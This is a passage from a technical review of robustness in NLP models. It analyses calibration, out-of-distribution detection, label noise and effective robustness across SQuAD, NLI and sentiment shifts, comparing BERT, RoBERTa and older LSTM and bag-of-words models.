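Some of the older models did worse than chance. The bag-of-words model had an AUROC of 17 on newsgroup posts, so it was more confident about the post than about the film review in about five pairs out of six. Length may not fully explain this. Posts are usually much longer than a critic's sentence, and a sum of word weights can grow with every word, but averaged word2vec vectors, which don't grow in that way, scored only 19.

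RoBERTa, the most accurate model on new film reviews, had a worse false alarm rate than either BERT model, although its AUROC was level with theirs. The difference comes from two datasets. RoBERTa's false alarm rate was 61 per cent on Multi30K and 65 per cent on WMT16, compared with 23 and 44 per cent for BERT Large. On newsgroup posts, RoBERTa had the lowest rate of any model, at 22 per cent. AUROC depends on every pair of texts, whereas the false alarm rate depends on the few outside texts that a model is most confident about. If RoBERTa is almost certain about 6 per cent of the Multi30K captions, the threshold has to rise to nearly full confidence to catch some of them, and most film reviews are then flagged too.

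Even BERT Large's false alarm rate of 30.5 per cent would be hard to tolerate in practice. If 100 of every 10,000 incoming texts were not film reviews, the detector would catch 95 of them but also flag about 3,000 film reviews, so about 3 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

### Calibration in and out of domain

Low confidence is the right response to a motorcycle post, but a classifier trained on critics' sentences should be confident about an IMDb review if it usually classifies such reviews correctly. Under domain shift, the more useful property is calibration. A model is calibrated if it is right about 70 per cent of the time when its confidence is 70 per cent. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts n predictions into bins by confidence and computes

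ECE = Σₖ (bₖ / n) × |acc(k) − conf(k)|,

where bₖ is the number of predictions in bin k, and acc(k) and conf(k) are their accuracy and average confidence. If 800 of 1,000 predictions average 95 per cent confidence and 90 per cent accuracy, and the other 200 average 60 on both, the ECE is 0.8 × 5 = 4 points.

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, compared BERT and RoBERTa with ESIM and with decomposable attention (DA), a much smaller model. All four can compare the two texts of a pair word by word, so none is limited by encoding them separately. The tasks were NLI, recognizing paraphrases (from pairs of Quora questions to pairs of tweets) and choosing the most plausible continuation of a sentence (from SWAG to HellaSWAG). HellaSWAG is a version of SWAG built to exploit the statistical biases of pretrained models. Each figure is an average over five training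 runs.

| Shift | Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | ID ECE | OOD ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MultiNLI | DA | 84.6 | 57.1 | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| | ESIM | 88.3 | 60.9 | 1.3 | 12.8 |
| | BERT | 90.0 | 73.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.2 | 78.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Quora → Twitter | DA | 85.9 | 83.4 | 3.4 | 9.8 |
| | ESIM | 87.8 | 84.0 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| | BERT | 90.3 | 87.6 | 2.7 | 8.5 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.1 | 86.7 | 2.3 | 9.6 |
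| SWAG → HellaSWAG | DA | 46.8 | 32.5 | 6.0 | 40.4 |
| | ESIM | 52.1 | 32.1 | 7.0 | 19.6 |
| | BERT | 79.4 | 34.5 | 2.5 | 12.6 |
| | RoBERTa | 82.5 | 41.7 | 1.8 | 11.9 |

Desai and Durrett conclude that pretrained models are significantly better calibrated out of domain, with calibration error up to 3.5 times lower, but this holds for only two of the three shifts. On the third, from Quora questions to tweets, all four models are about equally poorly calibrated, and ESIM has a slightly lower error than the others. That shift also changes the labelling rule, since the Quora label depends on meaning, whereas two tweets count as paraphrases if they share a link. In domain, the older models are better calibrated on SNLI and worse on the other two tasks.

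RoBERTa was better calibrated than ESIM on MultiNLI largely because it lost less accuracy. ECE is at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so the table puts limits on each model's average confidence. Between SNLI and MultiNLI, ESIM's accuracy fell by 27 points and its average confidence by at least 13. RoBERTa's accuracy fell by only 12 points, and its confidence fell by between 7 and 14 if it was overconfident on MultiNLI, as its best temperature there (explained below) suggests. ESIM's confidence therefore probably fell at least as far as RoBERTa's.

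HellaSWAG is better evidence of a calibration advantage separate from accuracy. BERT was only 2.4 points more accurate than ESIM on it, but its calibration error was 7 points lower. BERT's average confidence must have dropped by more than 29 points between SWAG and HellaSWAG. DA got a third of its answers right and was probably about 73 per cent confident on average.

Temperature scaling, a common repair, divides the model's raw class scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. A T above 1 lowers the confidence without changing the predicted class. Desai and Durrett chose T on held-out ID text, which cut BERT's calibration error on MultiNLI from 7.0 to 3.6 but left it at 12.8 on HellaSWAG. The best T for BERT was 0.99 on SWAG and 3.61 on HellaSWAG, so the T that suited the old domain was far too low for the new one. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards 90 per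 cent certainty instead of 100, reduced RoBERTa's error on HellaSWAG from 11.9 to 2.1 but raised it on SWAG from 1.8 to 8.8.

### Later evidence on calibration

Later results for pretrained models are less favourable. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, trained the base version of RoBERTa on Amazon food reviews with three sentiment labels. Its accuracy was 90.9 per cent on those reviews, 70.3 on film reviews and 56.0 on tweets, while its average confidence fell only from 98.2 to 94.3 and 90.5. Its calibration error rose from 7.3 to 24.1 and 34.4. Even on the tweets it got wrong, its average confidence was 87 per cent. Chen and colleagues found that confidence keeps rising with training after accuracy levels off, so the length of fine-tuning may explain part of the contrast with Desai and Durrett's RoBERTa.

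Calibration under domain shift, like the accuracy gap, depends on which dataset is harder. When Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on DynaSent, a difficult sentiment dataset, and tested it on easier Amazon reviews, its accuracy rose from 78.6 to 85.5 and its calibration error fell from 17.1 to 12.5.

They also compared pretrained transformers with the same networks trained from random weights, a bidirectional LSTM and two word-count models, testing all of them in domain. Pretraining lowered the calibration error on SST-2 and a news dataset but made a negligible difference on MultiNLI and Yahoo questions. It consistently raised the models' confidence in their wrong answers. Mohta and Raffel, in *The Impact of Domain Shift on the Calibration of Fine-Tuned Models*, found that pretraining improves calibration less when the fine-tuning task comes from a different domain than the pretraining data.

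Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, found that all five pretrained models they tested became worse calibrated under shift, XLNet most of all. Models with lower error rates on the new domain also tended to have lower calibration errors on it, as one would expect if calibration under shift depends largely on accuracy. Larger versions were better calibrated out of domain but usually slightly worse in domain, a pattern Dan and Roth (2021) had also reported in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*.

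No recent study appears to have repeated Desai and Durrett's comparison of old and new text models under shift. The closest, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), reports that image classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models are substantially better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, though they are also more accurate. Recent work on text has mostly questioned how calibration is measured. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that differences in accuracy confound comparisons of ECE between language models.

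Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration*, which compares fine-tuned transformers with logistic regression. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time and always 99 per cent confident has an ECE of only 4 points, although its confidence does not help to find its mistakes. The paper therefore balances the weight of right and wrong predictions within each confidence bin. By that measure the transformers were markedly overconfident and substantially worse calibrated than their ECE indicated, although they were more accurate than logistic regression. Desai and Durrett's in-domain results are open to this objection because BERT and RoBERTa were about 90 per cent accurate on two of the three tasks. It applies less to HellaSWAG, where every model was wrong more often than right.

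Carrying a temperature over to a new domain is still difficult. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) tested two pretrained emotion classifiers on new domains. Their calibration errors were 12.0 and 10.1 points with a temperature chosen on the old domain. Choosing the temperature on labelled text from the new domain reduced the average error to about 6 points.

### Flipped training labels

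Mishra and colleagues flipped 0, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the training labels in SST-2 and IMDb. They trained ten of the benchmark's models on these labels and concluded that transformers are less robust to noisy data than the older models, particularly LSTMs. Each model was tested on the same dataset it was trained on, so a model could do well here and still transfer badly.

The conclusion is based on a measure that is essentially the change in the percentage of flipped labels divided by the change in accuracy, averaged over the four steps. As printed, the formula inverts this fraction for the steps beyond 50 per cent. The category scores were 245 for LSTMs, 136 for bag-of-words and summed embeddings, 110 for transformers and 87 for ConvNets.

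Such a ratio favors models whose accuracy barely changes, however low it is, and a classifier that always gave the same answer would score as infinitely robust. It also penalizes accuracy. A two-class training set contains no information when half its labels are flipped at random, so every model must fall to about 50 per cent, and a model that is still accurate with 30 per cent flipped has further to fall. By this measure, summed word2vec vectors were the most robust of the ten models. In the per-model table of highest accuracies, they fell from 80.76 to 80.53 when 30 per cent of the labels were flipped, while RoBERTa fell from 94.85 to 88.65 but was still the most accurate.

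That table does not settle the matter, because a second per-model table has different figures:

| Model | First table, 0% flipped | First table, 30% flipped | Second table, 0% flipped | Second table, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed word2vec | 80.76 | 80.53 | 79.04 | 75.40 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 86.25 | 82.93 | 86.25 | 82.93 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 85.91 | 81.67 | 85.74 | 81.27 |
| ConvNet, GloVe | 90.79 | 72.92 | 84.18 | 67.83 |
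| BERT Base | 91.36 | 80.39 | 91.36 | 80.39 |
| BERT Large | 93.65 | 87.97 | 92.74 | 72.47 |
| RoBERTa | 94.85 | 88.65 | 94.25 | 69.75 |

The published category results come from the second table and give the accuracy of the best model in each category at each noise level, not the category average. The transformers' apparent fall from 94.25 to 80.39 therefore compares RoBERTa's accuracy on clean labels with BERT Base's on noisy ones. The three transformers' average accuracy fell from 93.3 to 85.7 in the first table and from 92.8 to 74.2 in the second. The two LSTMs' accuracy fell from about 86 to 82 in both.

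So the LSTMs did lose fewer points than the transformers on either set of figures. Whether they ended up more accurate depends on the table, and the explanation is probably that the tables draw on different datasets. The training scores support this for RoBERTa. A model that learns the true pattern and ignores the flipped labels will disagree with many of its training labels. If its accuracy on clean text is a and a share q of the training labels is flipped, its expected training accuracy is

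a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q.

With a = 0.8865 and q = 0.3, this is 65.5 per cent, 23.2 points below RoBERTa's accuracy on clean text. The published difference for RoBERTa on IMDb is 22.8 points, so the 88.65 figure almost certainly belongs to IMDb, where RoBERTa memorized hardly any of the wrong labels. On SST-2, its training accuracy was slightly above its validation accuracy, which is consistent with the poor result of 69.75 and suggests that it fit wrong labels there.

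At least one of RoBERTa's other low scores looks like the result of a failed training run. Flipping 70 per cent of the labels is equivalent to flipping 30 per cent and swapping the class names. The scoring evidently allowed for this, since most models' scores rose again once more than half the labels were flipped. RoBERTa and BERT Large both scored 50.86 in the first table with half the labels flipped, and RoBERTa scored 50.86 again in both tables with 70 per cent flipped. Models that give the same answer to every input produce identical scores near 50.

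Mishra and colleagues also tried to find the flipped labels with RoBERTa. They fine-tuned it on a tenth of the data, trained many simple linear classifiers on its representations of the rest, and recorded how often the classifiers predicted each held-out label. Flipped labels should be hard to predict, but when 10 per cent of labels were flipped, the flipped ones were about equally common at nearly every level of predictability. Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign that noisy labels make this filtering method unreliable. However, any classifier that had learned to tell good reviews from bad would disagree with most of the flipped labels and agree with most of the others. The even spread means that these classifiers were close to guessing, and having 10 per cent of the labels wrong is not enough to explain that.

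## How far in-distribution accuracy predicts accuracy after a shift

In most of these comparisons, the pretrained transformers scored higher than the older models before the shift. Hendrycks and colleagues do not accept this as the reason for the transformers' smaller losses. In a note to their film-review results, they write that ID accuracy is "not perfectly predictive" of OOD accuracy. Other researchers have tested a hundred or more models on the same shift and found that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy closely. Both findings can be true, since an imperfect predictor can still be a good one. To explain BERT's smaller losses, we need to know whether BERT scores higher on new text than an older model with the same ID accuracy would.

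### Four new test sets for SQuAD

Miller and colleagues built their four new SQuAD test sets to change the source of the text and as little else as possible. They took passages from Wikipedia articles that SQuAD had not used, *New York Times* articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched the passage lengths to SQuAD's. Crowd workers then wrote and answered the questions, with nearly the same instructions, interface and pay as SQuAD's workers. Each set has between 7,900 and 10,100 questions.

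The researchers then ran more than 100 systems that others had submitted to SQuAD's public leaderboard since 2016. These ranged from early recurrent networks to BERT and XLNet, and each ran with its original weights and settings. For comparison, members of the research team answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500.

| Test set | Mean drop, systems (F1) | Mean drop, people (F1) | Slope, raw F1 | R², raw F1 | Slope, probit | R², probit |
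|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The slope is the number of points gained on the new test set for each extra point on SQuAD. R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that the fitted line accounts for. On all four sets, the systems' SQuAD scores accounted for most of the variation in their scores on the new text.

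The small drop on the new Wikipedia set means that neither years of tuning against SQuAD's test set nor the new group of crowd workers can explain much of the loss on Reddit and Amazon. The new questions are also still answerable. People averaged 95.1 on SQuAD, the same as XLNet, but they scored 92.1 on Amazon while XLNet scored 81.7. Miller and colleagues also compared the sets by answer type, sentence structure and the reasoning required, but none of these explained the drops. On Reddit, for example, the different mix of answer types would account for only 2 or 3 of the 14 points lost.

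XLNet is the clearest exception to the linear trend. Its F1 fell from 95.1 on SQuAD to 84.4 on the *New York Times* set, while that of another XLNet system, XLNet-123, fell only from 94.9 to 92.8. XLNet's exact match score fell much further than its F1, by about 40 points, so many of its answers must have overlapped with the reference without matching it. The large drop remained after Miller and colleagues standardized unusual characters and punctuation. Since XLNet-123 did not have the problem, the cause was probably specific to the first system's submission and not XLNet's pretraining.

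The high R² values are also partly due to the wide range of systems, whose SQuAD scores run from 54.7 to 95.1. An R² of 0.94 leaves 6 per cent of the variance unexplained, so the scatter around the line is about a quarter as wide as the spread among all the systems (√0.06 ≈ 0.24). Systems with the same ID score can therefore still differ sizeably after the shift. Three systems scored exactly 86.7 on SQuAD. On Amazon, an ensemble called DNET (not the MRQA winner) scored 72.0, about the same as a BERT system at 71.8, while Reinforced Mnemonic Reader, a model published before BERT, scored 66.6. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are within a point of each score, so sampling error does not explain the 5-point difference.

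### BERT's smaller drop on the probit scale

The probit scale stretches differences near the top of the range, so a drop of 10 points from 93 counts for more than a drop of 10 points from 77. On that scale, a model's loss is Φ⁻¹(ID score) − Φ⁻¹(OOD score). For BERT Large on Amazon, it is

Φ⁻¹(0.927) − Φ⁻¹(0.808) = 1.454 − 0.871 = 0.583.

The table gives published F1 scores for three leaderboard systems and the probit losses calculated from them. The second system, listed on the leaderboard as BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo, is DocQA with ELMo's vectors as extra input.

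| System | SQuAD | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon | Probit loss, New York Times | Probit loss, Reddit | Probit loss, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 73.8 | 59.6 | 56.2 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| DocQA with ELMo | 85.9 | 82.7 | 72.6 | 69.2 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| BERT Large | 92.7 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

On Amazon, BiDAF lost 21.0 points, DocQA with ELMo 16.7 and BERT Large 11.9, but all three lost about the same amount on the probit scale. BERT's higher SQuAD score is therefore enough to account for its smaller drop in points. On the other two test sets, BERT had the largest probit loss of the three models. This is consistent with the fitted slopes, which are below 1 and so imply that better systems lose slightly more on that scale.

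This conclusion depends on the choice of scale. BERT Large led BiDAF by 15.5 points on SQuAD. Based on the slope of 1.36 fitted to raw scores, that lead should grow to 21.1 points on Amazon, but it grew to 24.6, so BERT has 3.5 points more effective robustness than BiDAF on this scale. On the probit scale, the difference is only about 1 point. The probit line fits the Amazon scores better, so the smaller figure is more credible.

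Three systems may not be representative, but two further calculations from the same results support the same conclusion. The first compares systems with similar SQuAD scores. Three BERT systems on the leaderboard scored between 86.7 and 88.0 on SQuAD, which is unusually low for BERT and similar to the best earlier systems. They averaged 74.4 on Reddit. Nine systems whose names do not mention BERT scored between 86.7 and 88.2 on SQuAD and averaged about 73.9 on Reddit. At least one of the nine used ELMo, so this compares BERT with its predecessors rather than with systems that had no pretraining.

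Adding ELMo's pretrained vectors to DocQA raised its score from 81.0 to 85.9 on SQuAD and from 65.8 to 72.6 on Reddit, which reduced the gap from 15.2 to 13.3 points. But the drop on the probit scale hardly changed, from 0.47 to 0.48, so ELMo didn't make DocQA more robust than its higher SQuAD score would predict. In the sentiment results, by contrast, an LSTM with ELMo scored 12 points higher on Amazon product reviews than a Naive Bayes classifier with the same accuracy on IMDb.

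### Shifts where BERT did better than its ID score implies

The same calculation gives a different result for NLI. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI, the probit loss was about 0.94 for the bidirectional LSTM, 0.91 for KIM, 0.84 for ESIM with ELMo and 0.61 for BERT. BERT's accuracy advantage on SNLI is far too small to explain its smaller loss. A line through KIM and BERT would have a slope of about 4, whereas every probit slope in the SQuAD study is below 1.

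A probit line through the scores of the four models (out of six) without language-model pretraining gives a rough estimate of effective robustness. The line has a slope of about 1.24 and predicts 65.9 per cent on MultiNLI for a model with BERT's SNLI accuracy. BERT scored 75.5, almost 10 points higher, and ESIM with ELMo was 3 points above the line. The estimate is crude because the line is fitted to only four models and extended beyond the most accurate of them, but BERT's advantage is about twice the 5-point difference between SQuAD systems with identical in-distribution scores. BERT also had the smallest probit loss in the other direction, from MultiNLI to SNLI, at 0.14 against 0.23 to 0.35 for the rest. ESIM with ELMo had the largest loss, so ELMo's small advantage appeared only from SNLI to MultiNLI.

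The film reviews are a better test in one respect, because several models had almost the same ID accuracy and can be compared without fitting a line. BERT Base, the GloVe LSTM and the two ConvNets were trained on IMDb and all scored between 91.0 and 91.8 there. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested them on SST-2, the probit losses were 0.24 for BERT Base, 0.39 and 0.50 for the ConvNets, and 0.52 for the LSTM. The small differences in ID accuracy cannot explain such large differences in loss, although each score comes from one training run.

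Two of the simplest models, averaged GloVe vectors and bag-of-words, had probit losses of 0.22 and 0.29, about the same as BERT Base, BERT Large and RoBERTa (0.24 to 0.26). These five models could share a line with a slope near 1, with the LSTMs and ConvNets below it. On this reading, the LSTMs and ConvNets were unusually fragile, perhaps because they had learned patterns in IMDb that do not hold for critics' sentences, and BERT was no more robust than its accuracy would predict. Averaged word2vec vectors are an exception, with a loss of 0.55.

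In-distribution scores explain most of the difference between the models from SST-2 to IMDb, but not from IMDb to SST-2. In the SST-2 to IMDb shift, the GloVe LSTM, BERT Base and RoBERTa all had probit losses between 0.22 and 0.25, although their SST-2 scores ranged from 87.4 to 95.6.

The contrast with SQuAD may come partly from the form of the task. A sentiment or NLI model can often guess the label from a few words, such as "horror" or a negation, and these clues may be useless in another dataset. A reading comprehension system has to find its answer in the passage, which leaves less room for such shortcuts. Miller and colleagues also repeated SQuAD's procedure for writing questions, so any shortcut that comes from that procedure would still work on their new sets. Nobody has tested over 100 old and new models on the sentiment or NLI shifts, so it is hard to tell whether the tasks really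 differ or the contrast is due to chance in samples of ten models or fewer.

### One trend for fine-tuned transformers

Awadalla and colleagues extended the SQuAD study to more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. They used SQuAD as the in-distribution dataset and tested on 15 others: the four sets from Miller and colleagues and eleven more, including NewsQA, TriviaQA, biomedical articles and English exams from China. Every model is a transformer, so the results do not show whether an LSTM would follow the same trend.

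The usual way to adapt such a model is to add an output layer that marks the start and end of the answer, then train the whole model on SQuAD. Among models adapted this way, the SQuAD score largely determined the average F1 on the other datasets. This relationship looked the same for models that read text in both directions, like BERT, generate it one word at a time, like GPT-2, or combine the two designs, like T5. Training only a small share of the parameters did not help, and neither did RXF and FreeLB, two methods that add small disturbances during fine-tuning and are intended to increase robustness.

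Awadalla and colleagues list as a limitation that these models differed in pretraining text as well as architecture. Worse pretraining data could have hidden the benefit of a better architecture. The simplest interpretation, though, is that neither difference moved fine-tuned models far from the common trend. An average over 15 datasets could still hide a benefit on one or two of them.

Among fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, average effective robustness did not correlate strongly with the number of parameters. Models within each family share the same pretraining text and design. A bigger model may still do better on new text, but by about as much as its higher SQuAD score would predict.

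Most of the fine-tuned models were trained only once, but Awadalla and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning for RoBERTa Large with different random starting weights and example orders. Its robustness did not differ substantially between runs, which is reassuring because BERT's results on HANS varied widely between training runs.

### Models above the line and the choice of ID test

Some of the 350 models lay clearly above the trend. Models used zero-shot or with in-context learning had higher OOD scores than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. A zero-shot model gets the passage and the question with no training on SQuAD. In in-context learning, the input also includes a few solved examples, but the model's parameters do not change.

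Light fine-tuning preserved some of this advantage, depending on the method. Models that learned from a few examples to write out the answer as text were more robust than models that learned to mark a span with a new output layer. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of SQuAD training examples for several GPT models from 16 to 1,024, SQuAD scores rose and effective robustness fell. GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters were more robust than the other models trained on few examples. They were also the two largest, so the cause could be their size or their design.

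Higher effective robustness did not mean better answers on new text. The best fine-tuned model and the best in-context model had similar average scores on the 15 out-of-distribution datasets, but the fine-tuned model counts as less robust because it scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD.

Systems trained on several question datasets can also score above the line. Miller and colleagues tested five entries from the MRQA competition, whose training data combined SQuAD with five other datasets. The table compares three of them with leaderboard systems that had nearly the same SQuAD score.

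| System | Source | SQuAD | New York Times | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi (XLNet) | MRQA | 94.7 | 93.4 | 88.0 |
| XLNet-123 | SQuAD leaderboard | 94.9 | 92.8 | 84.9 |
| BERT-cased-whole-word | MRQA | 93.4 | 91.7 | 84.0 |
| Tuned BERT-1seq Large | SQuAD leaderboard | 93.3 | 90.8 | 82.2 |
| HierAtt (BERT Base) | MRQA | 87.8 | 86.1 | 77.4 |
| BERT-Compound | SQuAD leaderboard | 87.8 | 84.3 | 74.8 |

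Delphi had the highest score on Reddit and also on Amazon, at 87.7, and Miller and colleagues single it out as substantially above the line. They describe many of the other multi-dataset systems as little or no more robust than the rest. But in these pairs, each MRQA system beat its counterpart on both new sources, by 1.8 to 3.1 points on Reddit. The systems in each pair differ in more than their training data, so the extra datasets are only a likely cause of the higher scores.

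Some image classifiers also do better after a shift than their in-distribution accuracy predicts. Taori and colleagues found that, among the more accurate classifiers, the main exceptions had trained on much more data than the rest, but not every classifier with extra data did better than predicted.

All these exceptions have a problem, because the calculation assumes that the ID test matches each model's training data, and for these models it matches only partly or not at all. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this matters for image classifiers. It compares models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, with models trained on ImageNet, testing both on a newer set called CIFAR-10.2. The ImageNet models looked more robust when accuracy on CIFAR-10 was held equal, but the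 CIFAR-10 models did when accuracy on ImageNet was held equal.

The reason is that a model does relatively badly on an ID test that does not match its own training data. The low ID score leads to a low predicted OOD score, and the model then beats the prediction. Shi and colleagues correct for this by predicting the OOD score from two ID tests, one for each training set:

logit(expected OOD) = a + b₁ × logit(ID₁) + b₂ × logit(ID₂).

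Using two in-distribution (ID) tests instead of one replaces the fitted line with a plane. Across 148 models, this reduced the ImageNet models' average effective robustness on CIFAR-10.2 from 3.9 points to 0.6 and raised R² from 0.981 to 0.996. Adding the second test also reduced the apparent robustness of models like CLIP, which learn from captioned images and had seemed exceptionally robust.

Shi and colleagues did not test text models, but their argument applies directly to zero-shot question answering. A model that has never trained on SQuAD has not learned its conventions, such as how much of a phrase to include in the answer. Its SQuAD score will therefore be low for its general ability, which places it above the line fitted to models that did learn those conventions. Effective robustness declines between 16 and 1,024 examples, as expected if much of the advantage came from not knowing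 the conventions.

The MRQA systems are a less extreme case because SQuAD was one of their six training datasets. A fair prediction of their accuracy after the shift might use their scores on all six. Delphi beat the leaderboard systems outright on Reddit and Amazon, so its result does not depend entirely on this correction. The in-context models had no such lead over the best fine-tuned model.

The objection may even affect the comparison of BERT with BiDAF. Both were trained on SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia, but BERT had also been pretrained on Wikipedia. If this raised BERT's score more on Wikipedia than on Amazon reviews, the OOD score predicted from its ID score is too high, and the line understates its robustness. Testing this would require two BERT models that differ only in whether their pretraining included Wikipedia.

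### Shifts with a weaker, curved or reversed relation

Awadalla and colleagues' average over 15 datasets hides some irregular results. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz clues with web snippets, higher SQuAD scores brought only small gains, and most zero-shot and in-context models lost their advantage over fine-tuned ones. On DROP, which asks quantitative questions, scores rose slowly until models reached about 70 F1 on SQuAD and then much faster, so a single straight line would mispredict scores on both sides of that point.

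In-distribution accuracy also predicts accuracy after a shift less well when the test text is written to mislead the models. Miller and colleagues tested their systems on SQuAD passages with an added distracting sentence, chosen for each question from several candidates to hurt performance the most. The probit line had an R² of 0.82, compared with 0.94 for the natural shifts to Reddit and Amazon text.

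Broader benchmarks suggest that the relation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance is usually positive, but that its slope has to be measured for each new dataset. *GLUE-X* (2022) tested 21 pretrained models on eight classification tasks. ID and OOD performance had a linear relation in most cases, and the strength of that relation depended mainly on the OOD dataset.

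*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan et al., 2023) introduced BOSS, a benchmark intended to make these tests harder and more systematic. According to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), BOSS covers five tasks: sentiment, toxicity detection, NLI, reading comprehension and finding names in text. Each task has one large, varied ID dataset, such as Amazon reviews for sentiment or MultiNLI for NLI, and three OOD datasets. The results again showed a positive correlation between ID and OOD performance, according to another survey, *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024).

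BOSS also compares small fine-tuned models with large language models. Yuan found that the small models did significantly better on ID examples, but large models with in-context learning did better on OOD examples. This is a stronger result for in-context learning than the one on SQuAD, where the best model of each kind did about equally well on new datasets. The objection about mismatched ID tests does not apply here, because the comparison uses the OOD scores themselves and does not rely on a predicted score.

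The correlation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy can even be negative. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) cites published results on three NLI benchmarks where models with higher ID scores had lower OOD scores. The same researchers found a positive correlation in question-answering experiments with milder shifts. The paper links the negative correlation to severe shifts and to biases and shortcuts in NLI training data. Learning such a shortcut can raise a model's ID score and lower its OOD score. In the SNLI and MultiNLI results, by contrast, models that did better on SNLI generally did better on MultiNLI too.

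Recent work has extended the idea from accuracy to the loss of language models, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another, and found that the pretraining data determines the trend. Model size, training settings, the method of splitting text into tokens, and large differences in architecture had little effect. One such difference was between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, a state-space model that carries a running summary of the text forward somewhat as an LSTM does.

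This finding implies that models with different pretraining data can lie on different lines, which is hard to reconcile with a single line for all models. It does not directly contradict the SQuAD results, which concern F1 after fine-tuning, because training on thousands of labelled examples may remove differences in loss that existed before fine-tuning. The finding also makes pretraining data a more likely source of extra robustness than architecture, at least for modern language models.

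*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats the link between ID and OOD performance as something to remove before studying robustness. It follows language models through fine-tuning on small samples of MultiNLI or SNLI and records their scores on several OOD test sets. For each test set, a regression predicts the OOD score from the ID score. The study then correlates what remains across pairs of test sets:

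rᵈ = (OOD score on test set d) − fᵈ(ID score).

If these remainders are correlated across test sets, a model that does better than expected on one new source should also do so on another. Otherwise, effective robustness describes a particular pairing of model and test set, and it makes little sense to call a model robust in general.

Reinforced Mnemonic Reader and DNET both scored 86.7 on SQuAD, but Reinforced Mnemonic Reader scored lower on all three new sources, by 0.9 points on the *New York Times*, 4.9 on Reddit and 5.4 on Amazon. The faulty XLNet submission also scored lower than XLNet-123 on all three, but the gap was largest on the mildest shift. It was 8.4 points on the *New York Times*, 5.9 on Reddit and 4.0 on Amazon.

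## Separating pretraining from architecture

BERT differs from a GloVe LSTM in both its network and its pretraining. Separating the two effects requires four kinds of model, one for each combination of network and pretraining. The 2020 benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues includes only two of them.

| | Word vectors pretrained, or nothing | Pretrained as a language model |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | in the benchmark (word2vec and GloVe LSTMs) | missing; ELMo comes closest |
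| Transformer | missing; other studies trained some from random weights | in the benchmark (BERT, RoBERTa and others) |

Write s(L,0) for the OOD score of an LSTM without language-model pretraining, s(T,1) for that of a transformer with it, and so on. The benchmark measures the left-hand side of

s(T,1) − s(L,0) = [s(T,1) − s(T,0)] + [s(T,0) − s(L,0)].

The first bracket is the effect of pretraining a transformer, and the second is the effect of replacing an LSTM with a transformer when neither is pretrained. The sum could be the same if attention accounted for all of it, if a pretrained LSTM could match BERT, or if pretraining helped transformers much more than LSTMs.

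### Pretrained LSTMs and ConvNets

The film-review experiment by Kaushik and colleagues is the cleanest test of a pretrained LSTM, because each input is a single text and joint encoding plays no part. These are the probit losses from IMDb to the three new domains, calculated from their accuracies:

| Model | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM, no pretraining | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
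| LSTM with ELMo | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| BERT Base | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

BERT had higher accuracy everywhere, but the LSTM with ELMo lost less accuracy on all three domains. The LSTM's IMDb score comes from only 488 reviews, but even if its true IMDb accuracy were two standard errors higher, it would still lose less than BERT on Amazon and Yelp, though not on Twitter. A model can therefore transfer well between kinds of review without being a transformer.

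The Bi-LSTM's small size weakens it as a control. It had 50-dimensional word vectors and 50 hidden units in each direction, while the other LSTM had 128 units and took 1,152-dimensional input. Kaushik and colleagues also tried a larger Bi-LSTM, but it overfitted.

ELMo helped much less on NLI. Adding it to ESIM reduced the average loss between SNLI and MultiNLI by under 2 points, whereas BERT's loss was about half of ESIM's. ELMo also left DocQA's probit loss on the new SQuAD test sets almost unchanged. ELMo and BERT differ in several ways besides architecture, so these results are not clear evidence in favour of the transformer.

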